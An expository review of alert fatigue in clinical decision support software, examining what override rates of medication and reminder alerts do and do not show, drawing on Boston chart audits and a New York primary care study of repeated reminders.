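# Alert fatigue and high override rates in clinical decision support

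## Clinical alerts, and what an override rate does and does not show

Clinical decision support is software that gives doctors, nurses and pharmacists advice about a particular patient, usually inside the electronic health record, the digital chart of each patient's history, test results and orders. Much of that advice comes as alerts, which are messages on the clinician's screen. An alert might warn that a new prescription interacts with a drug the patient already takes, that a blood test is overdue, or that a hospital patient may be developing sepsis (the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection). Clinicians dismiss most alerts, in some systems more than nine in ten. Researchers commonly attribute this to alert fatigue, a decline in clinicians' appropriate responses that they think is caused by too many alerts or by irrelevant ones.

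Override rates concern alerts, not alarms such as the beep of a bedside monitor. Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, distinguish the two by their source. Software generates an alert from a rule, an order, an entry in the record or a predictive model, while a device generates an alarm from a measurement on the patient or a technical fault.

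### How an alert fires, and what the clinician clicks

Some alerts are rule-based, meaning that people write a condition in advance, such as "drug A ordered while drug B is active", and the software shows a message whenever the condition holds. When a prescriber enters an order, the software checks the new drug against the patient's current drugs, recorded allergies, age and perhaps kidney function, using a database of known hazards. It relies only on the record. The message still appears if the allergy list is out of date, or if one of the two drugs is a skin cream that hardly enters the blood.

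A predictive alert appears when a risk score crosses a set threshold. A statistical or machine-learning model computes the score from vital signs, laboratory results and other entries. Lowering the threshold misses fewer cases but produces more false warnings, and when the danger is rare, even a model that seems accurate can produce mostly false warnings. For example, if 100 of 10,000 patients have sepsis and a model flags 80 of them, along with 5 percent of the other 9,900 patients (495 people), staff receive 575 alerts, of which 80 are correct. The positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that warn of a real danger, is then about 14 percent.

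Many alerts are interruptive, meaning that a window opens over the order screen and the clinician must answer or close it before continuing. The clinician can cancel, change or keep the order. Keeping it often requires picking a reason from a list, though some systems accept "other" without an explanation. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) found across 23 studies that the most common reasons were that the prescriber would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. A stricter kind of alert, the hard stop, blocks the order unless the clinician changes it or obtains an exception.

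Other systems never interrupt the prescriber. *Event Analysis for Automated Estimation of Absent and Persistent Medication Alerts* (Bittmann, Scherkl and colleagues, 2024) describes one at Heidelberg University Hospital, where prescribers have to open a separate window to see any alerts. The window lists them in a table with the most severe at the top, using black for a forbidden combination, red for severe and orange for moderate. Clicking a line shows the detail. Nobody has to mark an alert as accepted or rejected, and the software does not record whether anybody looked.

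To override an alert is to dismiss it without doing what it advises. The override rate is the number of alerts that clinicians override divided by the number the software shows them. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 17 papers on how physicians respond to drug alerts and concluded that an override may often be justified. Van der Sijs, in *Overriding drug safety alerts in CPOE* (computerized physician order entry, the software in which doctors write their orders), describes several ways an override can happen. The physician may not have read the message, may have misunderstood it, may have understood it and decided that the drug's benefit outweighs its risk, or may have meant to cancel and picked the wrong option. The log records the same override in all four cases.

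Researchers sometimes review charts to judge whether overrides were appropriate, meaning clinically right by stated criteria. In the studies that Poly and colleagues gathered, the reviewers, mostly pharmacists and physicians, compared the prescriber's reason with the patient's chart and published guidelines. Reviewers within a study agreed closely, with kappa values from 0.79 to 0.97 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But each team wrote its own criteria, and the share of overrides that teams judged appropriate ranged from 29.4 to 100 percent. An override can also be appropriate when the alert is correct. For example, a doctor may rightly override a warning about a real interaction because the patient needs both drugs and the doctor has already ordered tests that will catch problems early.

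### The published rates

In their review, van der Sijs and colleagues reported override rates of 49 to 96 percent for drug safety alerts, based on nine studies. They tabulate the rates with their denominators, five of which appear here.

| Setting and year of publication | Kind of alert | Orders | Alerts per 100 orders | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching hospital, Seattle, 2002 | Drug interactions, allergies | 42,641 | 11 | 78% |
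| Teaching hospital, New York, 2002 | Wrong dose for patients with kidney disease | 4,596 | 11 | 68% |
| Teaching hospital, Amsterdam, 2003 | Drug interactions, overdoses, duplicate orders | 150,358 | 36 | 90% |
| Primary care, Boston, 2003 | Drug interactions, allergies | 24,034 | 14 | 94% |
| Primary care, Montreal, 2004 | Seven kinds together | 6,260 | 30 | 55% |

The summary of the range leaves out an exception. In a study from 2000 that covered 87,789 orders, physicians overrode 90 percent of alerts overall but only 27 percent of the warnings about serious overdoses. The 49 percent at the bottom of the range is one hospital's lowest rate for alerts about definite drug allergies over five years, during which the rate rose to 73 percent.

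Fourteen years later, Poly and colleagues found almost the same range, 46.2 to 96.2 percent, in studies from 2000 to 2019. Two later papers pooled override rates for drug-interaction alerts alone. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (Felisberto and colleagues, 2024) combined 16 articles and found a rate of 90 percent (95 percent confidence interval 85 to 95). *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), an unreviewed preprint, included 44 studies, 25 of them on how clinicians accept or override alerts. Its pooled rate was 79.8 percent (73.0 to 86.7), and rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4 to 95.7 percent.

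*An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that 92,272 inpatient orders at a single hospital produced 7,098 drug-interaction alerts. Physicians overrode 92 percent of them, so fewer than 600 alerts had any visible effect on an order.

### Why the figures differ

Two pooled estimates of supposedly the same quantity differ by ten percentage points, and their confidence intervals barely overlap. Felisberto and colleagues report an I² of 100 percent, which largely explains the gap. I² is the share of the variation between studies that sampling chance cannot account for, so practically all of the spread reflects real differences between hospitals, alerts and methods of counting. The interval of 85 to 95 percent is for the average across sixteen dissimilar settings, and it is a poor guide to the override rate at another hospital.

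The override rate depends heavily on which alerts a hospital switches on. In the 2000 study, the same physicians using the same software overrode 93 percent of low-level interaction warnings, 53 percent of minor overdose warnings and 27 percent of serious overdose warnings. Screening out unimportant alerts also lowers the rate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied primary care practices that used a set of interaction alerts with most of the clinically unimportant ones removed. Clinicians there accepted 40 percent of 24,849 alerts and overrode the rest. A hospital can therefore lower its override rate without any change in clinicians' behavior, either by showing fewer pointless alerts or by removing useful ones that clinicians happen to dislike.

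The definition of an override matters at least as much. Most studies count clicks in the alert window, but one of the common override reasons in the lists that Poly and colleagues compiled is "will adjust dose as recommended". A clinician who picks that reason is logged as overriding the alert, even though they are about to do what it advised.

The alternative is to ignore the clicks and check whether the prescription later changed. Bittmann and colleagues had to do this because the Heidelberg system logs no clicks. They split each hospital stay into 24-hour intervals and checked whether an alert present in one interval was still there in the next. They excluded alerts from one-time prescriptions and alerts that first appeared on the day of discharge, since neither kind has a following day to compare. Of the remaining 11,428 alerts, 56.1 percent disappeared while the patient was still in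 hospital. Among drug-interaction alerts, 80.9 percent did (1,915 of 2,366). Counting every disappearance as acceptance would give an override rate of about 19 percent for interaction alerts, compared with 80 to 90 percent in the pooled click-based estimates.

That reading is too generous, as the Heidelberg team say. Doctors often change prescriptions because a drug isn't working, causes side effects, or has reached the end of its course, and without a comparison group nobody can separate those changes from the ones an alert prompted. The click-based rate probably understates how many alerts influence care. The true share lies somewhere between the two estimates, but neither method can show where.

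Uptake can also be confused with an override rate. *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?* (Kouri, Yamada and colleagues, 2022) pooled controlled trials to estimate how often clinicians used the software when they had the chance, and found an uptake of 34.2 percent (23.2 to 47.1). Subtracting that figure from 100 does not give an override rate, because it covers tools that clinicians have to open themselves as well as pop-up alerts, and many of the trials counted patients or clinicians, whereas override studies count alerts. The review may be more telling about how rarely trials report uptake. Of 443 otherwise eligible trials that tested whether software improved care, only 55 reported it.

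### What researchers mean by alert fatigue

None of these rates measures fatigue, though researchers often treat them as if they did. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) looked for the criteria researchers use to decide that fatigue is present. They searched three databases for systematic reviews, assuming that reviewers would have to define alert fatigue to select their studies. Only one of the 22 reviews they included, by Kane-Gill and colleagues (2017), gave an operational definition, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy for fatigue.

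Because the team had so little to report, it widened its aim and recorded every alert statistic in the 22 reviews. Twelve reviews gave the number of alerts, ten gave override rates, ten gave acceptance rates, and seven gave the positive predictive value or a similar measure. Three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. These counts are rough, because some reviews may share primary studies and a primary study may contain a definition that no review reported, but the imbalance between the statistics is large enough to hold despite these problems.

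Ray and colleagues also explain why the missing information matters for choosing a remedy. If clinicians were worn out, one would expect them to override all kinds of alert at similar rates, whether important or trivial. If they wrongly override one kind more than the others, such as drug interaction alerts, they may be misjudging that kind of risk, or the design of the message may hide how severe it is. Cutting the number of alerts would help if clinicians are exhausted, but if they are misjudging the risk, it would help less than making the severity plain and could remove warnings that patients need.

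Their own proposal is to measure fatigue as a statistically significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after controlling for other factors that affect how clinicians respond. Such a fall could come from desensitization, in which clinicians respond less to an alert after repeated exposure to it, or from cognitive overload, in which they respond less because they have more information than they can sort in the time available. (A study of primary care in New York tried to distinguish the two.) The team also mention distrust of the system as a possible cause. They call their propositions hypothetical and in need of empirical testing, and say the propositions rest on their interpretation of the concept of alert fatigue, not on evidence from the review.

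The proposal clearly improves on the override rate by counting right and wrong responses separately. But it takes a lot of work, since someone has to judge samples of responses repeatedly over months. It also misses clinicians who responded badly from the first day, because it looks for a decline. A hospital that installs a noisy system and measures its baseline in the second month, after staff have learned to click through alerts, would find no fatigue.

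### Two clinicians with the same override rate

In a hypothetical example, the software shows each of two clinicians 1,000 alerts, of which 50 are correct, so the positive predictive value is 5 percent.

| | Clinician A | Clinician B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts accepted, of 50 | 40 (80%) | 5 (10%) |
| Incorrect alerts accepted, of 950 | 60 (6.3%) | 95 (10%) |
| All alerts accepted, of 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
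| Override rate | 90% | 90% |

Two clinicians who each override 90 percent of alerts can differ widely in skill. Clinician A might accept 80 percent of the alerts that warn of real dangers, while clinician B accepts 10 percent of those and 10 percent of the incorrect ones, which is no better than accepting every tenth alert without reading it. A dashboard that displays override rates would show the two as equal.

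What separates them is discrimination: how much more often a clinician accepts correct alerts than incorrect ones. One can express it as the difference between the two acceptance rates, which is about 74 percentage points for A and zero for B. The override rate mixes the two acceptance rates together. Write p for the positive predictive value, h for the share of correct alerts that a clinician accepts and f for the share of incorrect alerts that the clinician accepts. Then

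override rate = 1 − [p × h + (1 − p) × f]

With p at 5 percent, incorrect alerts carry nineteen times the weight of correct ones in the override rate. A clinician who accepts every correct alert and one who accepts none can both have an override rate of 90 percent, if the first accepts 5.3 percent of incorrect alerts and the second accepts 10.5 percent. If A goes from accepting 40 of the 50 correct alerts to accepting 5, and still accepts 60 incorrect ones, A's override rate rises from 90 to 93.5 percent. A hospital could easily attribute that rise to a busy month.

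Under this formula, any fixed target for the override rate also looks odd. Van der Sijs mentions a proposal to cap the rate at 40 percent, which its proponents did not explain. In the example, a perfect clinician would override 95 percent of alerts. To meet the 40 percent target, a clinician would have to accept at least 600 alerts, of which at least 550 would be wrong.

Figures close to these occur in practice. Pharmaceutical Press describes a study of an emergency department in which 28 of 382 alerts over ten months, or 7.3 percent, were clinically appropriate. Staff overrode more than 90 percent of the alerts, and reviewers judged the response right in most cases. Even an ideal response would have meant overriding nearly 93 percent. The account omits how many of the 28 appropriate alerts staff acted on, so it does not show whether they responded more like A or like B.

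The study from the New York hospital in the table above comes closer to measuring how well physicians tell correct alerts from false ones. Its alerts concerned doses for patients with kidney disease, and physicians overrode 68 percent of all alerts and 48 percent of the correct ones. Van der Sijs gives the shares of false alerts in this study and the Boston one as 36.5 and 39 percent, without making clear which belongs to which. Only 39 percent is arithmetically possible for New York, and it implies that physicians overrode about 99 percent of the false alerts, so they were clearly telling the two kinds apart. The rates alone cannot show how many of the overrides of correct alerts were mistakes. In the Boston study, reviewers agreed with the physician in 95.6 percent of the cases where a valid alert was overridden.

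The first of two remaining questions is whether routinely dismissing alerts makes clinicians miss correct warnings, so that people who start out like A end up like B. For the reasons above, we cannot tell this from an override rate. We would need the acceptance rate for correct alerts, preferably at more than one point in time, or at least a close look at a case in which someone dismissed a correct warning.

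The other question is whether routinely dismissing alerts stops clinicians from noticing that the alerting system itself has gone wrong. An alert can malfunction, meaning it does not fire as its designers intended or its users expect. A predictive model can also drift, or lose accuracy after deployment because patients, practice or data have changed. Clinicians are the natural people to spot either problem, but they may be subject to automation bias, which means following a system's advice when it is wrong or missing a problem because the system did not flag it.

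If a software update silently disabled half of the 50 correct alerts in the example, the missing alerts would be left out of both the override count and the total. A's override rate would rise from 90 to about 92 percent, and B's would stay at 90. If a rule instead started firing for the wrong patients, the new alerts would reach clinicians who already dismiss nine in ten. Each would have to recognize that the new wrong alerts differ from the old ones before anybody thought of calling the people who maintain the software.

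## Medication warnings in Boston: how many dismissals were justified

Someone has to review patients' charts to find out whether clinicians dismissed correct warnings. Researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital, a teaching hospital in Boston, have done this repeatedly. David Bates of that hospital co-authored 16 of the 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, the review by Poly and colleagues. Much of what researchers know about justified overrides therefore comes from one group.

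### Three audits

The group's outpatient audit covers 2009 to 2011. Clinicians entered 2,004,069 medication orders, which triggered 157,483 alerts, about eight per hundred orders. Clinicians overrode 52.6 percent of the alerts. A third of the alerts were duplicate-drug alerts, which appear when the patient already seems to be taking the same drug or a similar one. Allergy and interaction alerts made up about a sixth each. The team revised its criteria for each kind of alert until the members agreed, then applied them to the charts behind 600 of the overrides. It judged 53 percent of those overrides appropriate.

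Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017), in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, also studied overrides, over three years in a 793-bed hospital. Prescribers overrode 73.3 percent of allergy, interaction and duplicate alerts. PSNet, the US government's patient safety website, summarized the paper in 2019 and gave the number of overridden alerts as nearly 340,000. Reviewers found about 60 percent of the overrides appropriate.

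In May 2015, before the third audit, the hospital switched from a record system it had built and tuned itself to a commercial one, and the number of alerts rose about fivefold. For the audit, the team collected alerts in six intensive care units from July 2016 to April 2017. The software showed 24,231 alerts of five kinds, and prescribers overrode 88.5 percent of them. The researchers reviewed only the subtypes they had picked in advance as frequent or dangerous, which left 2,448 overrides, nearly three-quarters of them for interaction alerts.

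Two clinical pharmacists separately judged whether each of these overrides was appropriate. They considered, for instance, whether the patient had reacted to the drug before, already took it at home, or was receiving comfort care only. A physician reviewed the cases on which they could not agree. The reviewers judged 81.6 percent of the overrides appropriate.

The table gives the share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate in each audit, by kind of alert.

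| Kind of alert | Outpatients | Inpatients | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 82% | 98% | not reviewed |
| Allergy | 92% | 96.5% | 83.4% |
| Drug interaction | 12% | 62% | 82% |
| Kidney function | 12% | 2.2% | 87.5% |
| Patient's age | 39% | 26.4% | 14.3% |
| Dose | not reviewed | not reviewed | 43.9% |
| Substitute drug preferred by the hospital or insurer | 57% | 82.5% | not reviewed |
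| All reviewed overrides | 53% | about 60% | 81.6% |

The 12 percent for outpatient interaction alerts, from the table in the review by Poly and colleagues, is hard to believe. It is identical to the figure for kidney alerts from the same audit. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, by members of the same group and covering the same three years, found 68.2 percent of interaction overrides appropriate in primary care. That study drew its 496 overrides from the 62 clinicians who overrode most, which should have lowered its figure, if anything.

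### Why allergy and duplicate alerts are so often wrong

Allergy alerts compare a new drug with the allergies listed in the patient's record, but that list is often a poor guide to what the patient can take. Acetaminophen (paracetamol) is the clearest example in the intensive care audit. It accounted for 99 of the 248 overrides in which the new drug exactly matched a recorded allergen. The record listed an allergy to acetaminophen alone in only ten of these 99 overrides. The rest involved recorded allergies to combination products, such as acetaminophen with the opioid oxycodone, where it is hard to tell which ingredient caused the reaction.

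A much larger and more recent study, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026), looked for the same problem in all 101,492 allergy alerts that prescribers saw in 2023 at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital. Prescribers overrode 98.9 percent of them. Only 9.7 percent of the alerts were for the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest were for a related drug. In 70 percent of cases the patient had already received the drug that triggered the alert, and in 52 percent they had received it after the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues therefore suggest that the hospital could suppress between 52 and 70 percent of its allergy alerts.

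The proposal's weak point is its assumption that a patient who has received a drug tolerates it. The patient may have reacted to it, and the researchers did not check for harm. But the finding fits the Boston group's own review of allergy alerts. In that review, the most common reason for overriding an alert was that the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction, and reviewers accepted more than 96 percent of the 250 overrides they sampled.

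Duplicate alerts go wrong for similar reasons. A patient may need two strengths of the same tablet, or a single extra dose, or may be switching from one drug to another. The intensive care team saw this with anticoagulants, the drugs that prevent blood clots. Doctors would stop one and order another at the same time, and the software would still count the first as active and warn about the pair, even though the doctor knew the patient would take only the new drug.

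The old software had the advantage for kidney alerts because it compared the order with a measured laboratory value and the hospital had made its rules as specific as possible. As a result, reviewers judged only 2.2 percent of dismissals justified. In intensive care in 2016 and 2017, the figure was 87.5 percent. An earlier review of intensive care patients at the same hospital, under the old software, had found 27 percent, so the difference in patients explains only part of the increase.

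The new software introduced new kidney alerts. About half of the overridden kidney alerts (154 of 303) were for potassium or magnesium, which the old system didn't have, and the researchers considered them clinically insignificant. Of the 170 set off by a sudden kidney injury, 88 appeared when the patient's kidneys were already recovering. The share of appropriate overrides rose because the hospital had started showing doctors worse alerts, not because doctors had become far better at dismissing them.

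### Justified dismissals and unread alerts

Four in five dismissals were justified, which is evidence against the claim that clinicians are careless, but it does not prove that they read the alerts. When most alerts are wrong, a clinician who dismisses them all without reading them will be right most of the time.

An audit of kidney alerts from May 2017 to April 2018 found that clinicians overrode all 37,100 alerts that advised a different dose and all 5,095 that advised avoiding the drug. Reviewers sampled 300 of each type and judged 12.5 percent of the dose alerts and 29.6 percent of the avoidance alerts appropriate. They also judged 90.5 percent of the dose overrides and 76.5 percent of the avoidance overrides appropriate. The 100 percent override rate may partly reflect how the software records responses. If it is accurate, clinicians responded the same way to good and bad alerts, yet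 most of their overrides were appropriate.

The Boston audits sampled only dismissed alerts, so they cannot show how often clinicians accepted correct alerts, but they do put a ceiling on a similar figure, the share of alerts worth following that clinicians followed. In the outpatient audit, clinicians accepted about 74,600 alerts and overrode 82,889. If the 600 reviewed overrides are representative, 47 percent of the overrides were mistakes, so clinicians wrongly dismissed about 39,000 alerts. If every accepted alert also deserved acceptance, clinicians followed 74,600 of roughly 113,600 good alerts, or 66 percent. The true share is lower if some of the accepted alerts were bad advice. The same calculation for intensive care gives at most 41 percent, though it is rougher because the reviewers there looked only at selected subtypes.

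Those ceilings leave room for many missed warnings, but they also suggest that clinicians noticed some, as does the intensive care audit. The prescribers who overrode 97.1 percent of kidney alerts overrode only 2.3 percent of alerts about drugs that are risky for older patients. Prescribers who clicked through every alert could not have produced that difference. The researchers think the alerts for older patients fitted the individual patient best, and reviewers judged 18 of the 21 overrides of these alerts to be wrong. But under the old software, intensive care prescribers had overridden 87.1 percent of the alerts for older patients. The drop is large enough to suggest that the new system displays or counts these alerts differently, in which case the 2.3 percent is weaker evidence that prescribers were reading them.

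Better evidence comes from the Seoul emergency department study that Pharmaceutical Press summarized, *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022). It examined alerts that appear as text in the order screen and need no reply. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed 382 of them, including ones that physicians had followed, which the Boston audits left out. Physicians followed 13 of the 28 clinically relevant alerts, or 46 percent, and at most 14 of the 354 irrelevant ones, or 4 percent. They were clearly telling relevant alerts from irrelevant ones, which puts them nearer to clinician A than to clinician B in the earlier example, but they still passed over more than half of the relevant alerts.

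The 46 percent figure is imprecise because it is based on only 28 relevant alerts, and the sample is unusual. Park and colleagues drew it from the 20 medication alerts that physicians often overrode, and took roughly equal numbers of alerts logged as overridden and as followed. The reviewers also agreed only moderately about whether an alert was relevant (kappa 0.47) and poorly about whether the physician's response was right (kappa 0.28).

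The study's most useful finding may be that the log overstated how often physicians followed alerts. It listed 182 alerts as followed, but the charts showed that many physicians had deleted the order when the alert appeared and then entered it again. The reviewers counted the same order within 48 hours as an override, and by that rule at least 155 of the 182 were overrides. Going by the log alone, 7 percent of the overridden alerts and 7.7 percent of the followed ones were relevant, so physicians would have seemed unable to tell relevant alerts from irrelevant ones. Researchers elsewhere who count an order as changed without checking what the doctor ordered next may also be overstating how often doctors comply.

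The Alabama figures suggest the opposite of the Seoul figures. Prescribers in Alabama overrode 98.8 percent of allergy alerts for patients who had never had the drug and 98.9 percent of the rest. If they were checking each alert against the patient's history, one would expect them to accept more alerts in the first group. When the recorded reaction was life-threatening, they overrode 98.5 percent. Physicians at the hospital told the researchers informally that they often know when a false alert is coming and pick a meaningless reason to get past it. The similar rates are consistent with prescribers having stopped reading the alerts, but do not prove it. Nine in ten alerts concerned a drug other than the one on the allergy list, so most of the alerts for patients new to the drug may have been wrong too.

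### What happened to the patients

The intensive care audit is one of the few that examined whether overrides led to harm. Patients received the drug after 1,636 of the 2,448 overrides. Two reviewers read summaries of what happened next and looked for adverse drug events, meaning injuries from a medication. They did not know whether their colleagues had judged each override appropriate. They found 4 definite events and 52 possible ones, which could have had another cause, such as the patient's illness.

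Harm was much more common after inappropriate overrides. Poly and colleagues cite 16.5 adverse events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of organ failure, the odds of harm were about six times as high after an inappropriate override (odds ratio 6.14, 95 percent confidence interval 4.63 to 7.71). Patients with inappropriate overrides also stayed in intensive care 2.25 days longer.

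The two headline rates exactly equal the unweighted averages of the rates for the five kinds of alert, so the 21 overrides of alerts about older patients count as much as some 1,800 overrides of interaction alerts. For interaction alerts alone, the rates were 11.4 and 2.0 per 100, which probably better reflect what happened in these units. For dose alerts they were 17.6 and 11.1, based on four adverse events in all. The sixfold ratio still holds, since the regression gives much the same result and the interaction figures are close to it, but the absolute risk of 16.5 per 100 is too high for the typical override.

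A second difficulty is that 36 of the 56 cases of harm were long QTc intervals. The QTc interval measures how long the heart takes to recover electrically between beats. A long interval raises the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm, but many patients with one feel nothing, and the researchers acknowledge that other studies might not count it as an injury. They counted any reading above 500 milliseconds. They also used the patient's QTc before the new drug when deciding whether an override was appropriate. A patient whose interval was already long was therefore more likely to have the override judged inappropriate and more likely to exceed 500 milliseconds afterwards, regardless of the drug's effect. The adjusted model did not include the starting QTc, so some of the sixfold difference probably reflects patients' risk before they received the drug.

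In the worst case in the audit, a patient taking the antiviral ritonavir arrived with a QTc of 535 milliseconds. A prescriber overrode an alert and added trazodone, a sedating antidepressant, while the patient was also receiving quetiapine for agitation. The patient's heart stopped, and death followed a few days later. The reviewers called it a possible adverse drug event. An alert about this combination was plainly worth reading, but nobody can say whether heeding it would have saved the patient.

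Other reviews by the group found less harm. PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in the intensive care* (2017) summarizes the earlier study under the old software. That study found 7 adverse drug events in a sample drawn from more than 47,000 overridden alerts, and these events were again more likely after an inappropriate override. In a study of alerts about excessive doses, the rates were 5.0 per 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones. When the researchers checked 43 overridden alerts about contraindicated combinations in the new system, they found no harm.

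Slight, Seger and colleagues (2018), in *The national cost of adverse drug events resulting from inappropriate medication-related alert*, used Boston data to estimate figures for the United States. They took a random sample of 40,990 adult inpatients at Brigham and Women's, with 1,639,294 medication orders, and used regression models to extend the results to the 29.7 million adult hospital discharges in 2014. With their basic model, they estimated that clinicians received 78.8 million alerts that year and wrongly overrode 5.5 million of them, leading to about 196,600 adverse drug events at a cost of between $871 million and $1.8 billion.

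These figures imply that the model assumes clinicians wrongly override 7 percent of all alerts, with 3.6 adverse events following every 100 wrong overrides and each event costing about $4,400 to $9,200 to treat. In the intensive care audit, clinicians overrode 88.5 percent of alerts, 18.4 percent of those wrongly. Those rates would more than double the model's number of wrong overrides, though intensive care patients are hardly typical. The model also assumes that Boston's orders and alerts resemble those of other American hospitals, many of which use different software. It treats the harm that follows a wrong override as preventable, but the Boston audits could show only an association between the two.

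Slight and colleagues call their cost range cautious because it leaves out lawsuits and the costs to injured patients. This makes their cost per event cautious, but their estimate of the number of events could be too high or too low by a large factor.

### What a reviewer with a chart can judge

All of these results depend on reviewers judging, weeks or years later, whether an override was right. Slight and colleagues estimate that clinicians and pharmacists together spent 175,000 hours on those 78.8 million alerts, or eight seconds per alert. A reviewer has the whole chart, written criteria and as much time as the case needs, and so can find a good reason for an override, such as an earlier course of the same drug, that the prescriber never considered. The audit then counts the override as justified, even though the prescriber may have dismissed the alert by reflex. Reviewers can also judge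 a sound override to be wrong, because prescribers know things that nobody writes down. The intensive care team concedes that it may have missed some of what prescribers considered.

The reasons physicians gave for overriding warnings do not show that the overrides were justified either. Poly and colleagues point out that nobody confirmed whether physicians who promised to monitor a patient did so. Among the 41 overridden dose alerts in the intensive care audit, most of them for sedatives, only 18 orders included instructions for withholding the drug if, for example, the patient's blood pressure fell.

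The criteria for an appropriate override vary even within this one group. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014) studied outpatient kidney alerts from the same years as the outpatient audit. Reviewers judged 29.4 percent of the overrides appropriate, compared with 12 percent in the audit. For dose alerts in intensive care, one study by the group gives 43.9 percent and another, from an overlapping period, gives 88.8 percent, though they covered different kinds of dose alert. The lowest published figure for interaction alerts, 0 percent, comes from 15 overrides in which the prescriber had chosen the reason "inaccurate warning".

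Only five of the 23 studies in the review by Poly and colleagues looked for adverse events. The intensive care team searched the charts only up to discharge, and it warns that some harms take longer to appear. Many of the overrides of contraindicated combinations in its study involved simvastatin, a cholesterol drug that can damage muscle when another drug slows its breakdown. That damage usually takes longer to develop than an intensive care stay lasts, so the low rate of harm after those overrides does not show that the patients were safe.

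## New York primary care: do repeated alerts lower the response?

The Boston audits each judged a sample of overrides from one period, so they cannot show whether clinicians stop reading alerts as more arrive. That requires following responses over months or years, as Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) did in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. They used records from the Institute for Family Health, a network of health centers in and around New York City that treats many patients with few other options for care.

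The records cover 112 primary care clinicians (93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners) from January 2010 to June 2013. Over 430,803 visits, the software showed 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, or about three per visit, and 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies, or about three for every four visits. The reminders usually appeared when the clinician opened the patient's record. Some were about vaccines, cancer screening or blood tests for diabetes. Others collected data for quality reporting, such as a request to record what type of asthma a patient had. The team counted a reminder as accepted if the clinician clicked "accept" or opened the ready-made list of orders that came with it.

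### Overload or desensitization

The team wanted to separate two explanations of alert fatigue that earlier researchers had seldom tested. One is cognitive overload, which means having too much to sort in the time available, and the other is desensitization through repeated exposure. Overloaded clinicians need fewer useless alerts or simpler work, while desensitized clinicians need old alerts retired or redesigned to look new.

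If overload causes alert fatigue, clinicians with more patients, sicker patients, more alerts per visit or more useless alerts should accept a smaller share of alerts. If desensitization is the cause, acceptance of a new alert should peak in the first months after launch and then fall.

Earlier evidence on overload was mixed. The 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden, and Bryant and colleagues also found none in 2014.

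The New York team could not read more than a million alerts to judge which were useless, so they counted repeats instead, meaning alerts that a clinician had already received for the same patient in the same year. For the median clinician, 26.2 percent of reminders and 31.8 percent of drug alerts were repeats. (The paper's abstract reverses the two figures.) Repeats can be far more common elsewhere. At the Alabama hospital that Masud and colleagues studied, patients who had any allergy alerts had an average of 11 in 2023.

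### Lower acceptance among clinicians with more reminders

The median clinician accepted 19.4 percent of reminders. Acceptance was 30 percent lower for each additional reminder per visit and 10 percent lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeated reminders. These are relative reductions, so one more reminder per visit would lower a clinician's acceptance rate from 19.4 percent to about 13.6 percent. Clinicians with sicker patients also accepted fewer reminders, but this association was no longer statistically significant after the team adjusted for the other factors (p = 0.06). The number of visits per year made no difference.

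Ancker and colleagues conclude that the results are consistent with overload, but other explanations fit too. The analysis uses an average acceptance rate for each clinician, so it mostly compares clinicians with one another. It does not track whether individual clinicians began to ignore reminders as they received more of them.

Part of the 30 percent fall may also come from dividing by a larger number of reminders. If a clinician has time for only a fixed number of extra tasks per visit, going from the median of 3.2 reminders to 4.2 would lower the acceptance rate by 24 percent, even though the clinician did as many of these tasks as before and was no less responsive. That figure is within the study's confidence interval for the fall, 18 to 40 percent.

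Low acceptance could cause repeated reminders, rather than the other way around. A flu vaccine reminder presumably returns at the next visit if the clinician closed it and gave no vaccine. Clinicians who accept few reminders would then see more repeats, which would produce the same association in the records. When clinicians had overridden a reminder the first time, they overrode later showings for that patient 87.9 percent of the time, compared with 51.9 percent when they had accepted the first. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9 and 58.4 percent. Fatigue could explain this difference, but so could clinicians making a decision about a patient and later seeing no reason to change it.

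Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted nearly twice as many reminders (ratio 1.91, confidence interval 1.39 to 2.64), which goes against the overload hypothesis. The team suspects an unmeasured factor, such as patients taking many drugs. That is plausible, but if an unmeasured factor can nearly double acceptance, another could account for a 30 percent fall in acceptance.

The null result for workload is weak because the team had to measure workload by counting each clinician's patients and visits per year at this one organization. The middle half of clinicians had between 630 and 2,287 visits a year, and many at the low end probably worked part-time. A part-time clinician can be just as rushed during a visit as a full-time one. The records contained nothing about time pressure, interruptions or noise, so the study does not rule out that hurried clinicians dismiss more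 alerts.

### Six new reminders

To test desensitization, the team selected reminders that were new during the study, stayed in use for at least six months, and went to at least ten clinicians five or more times each. Six reminders qualified, providing monthly acceptance rates for 46 clinicians.

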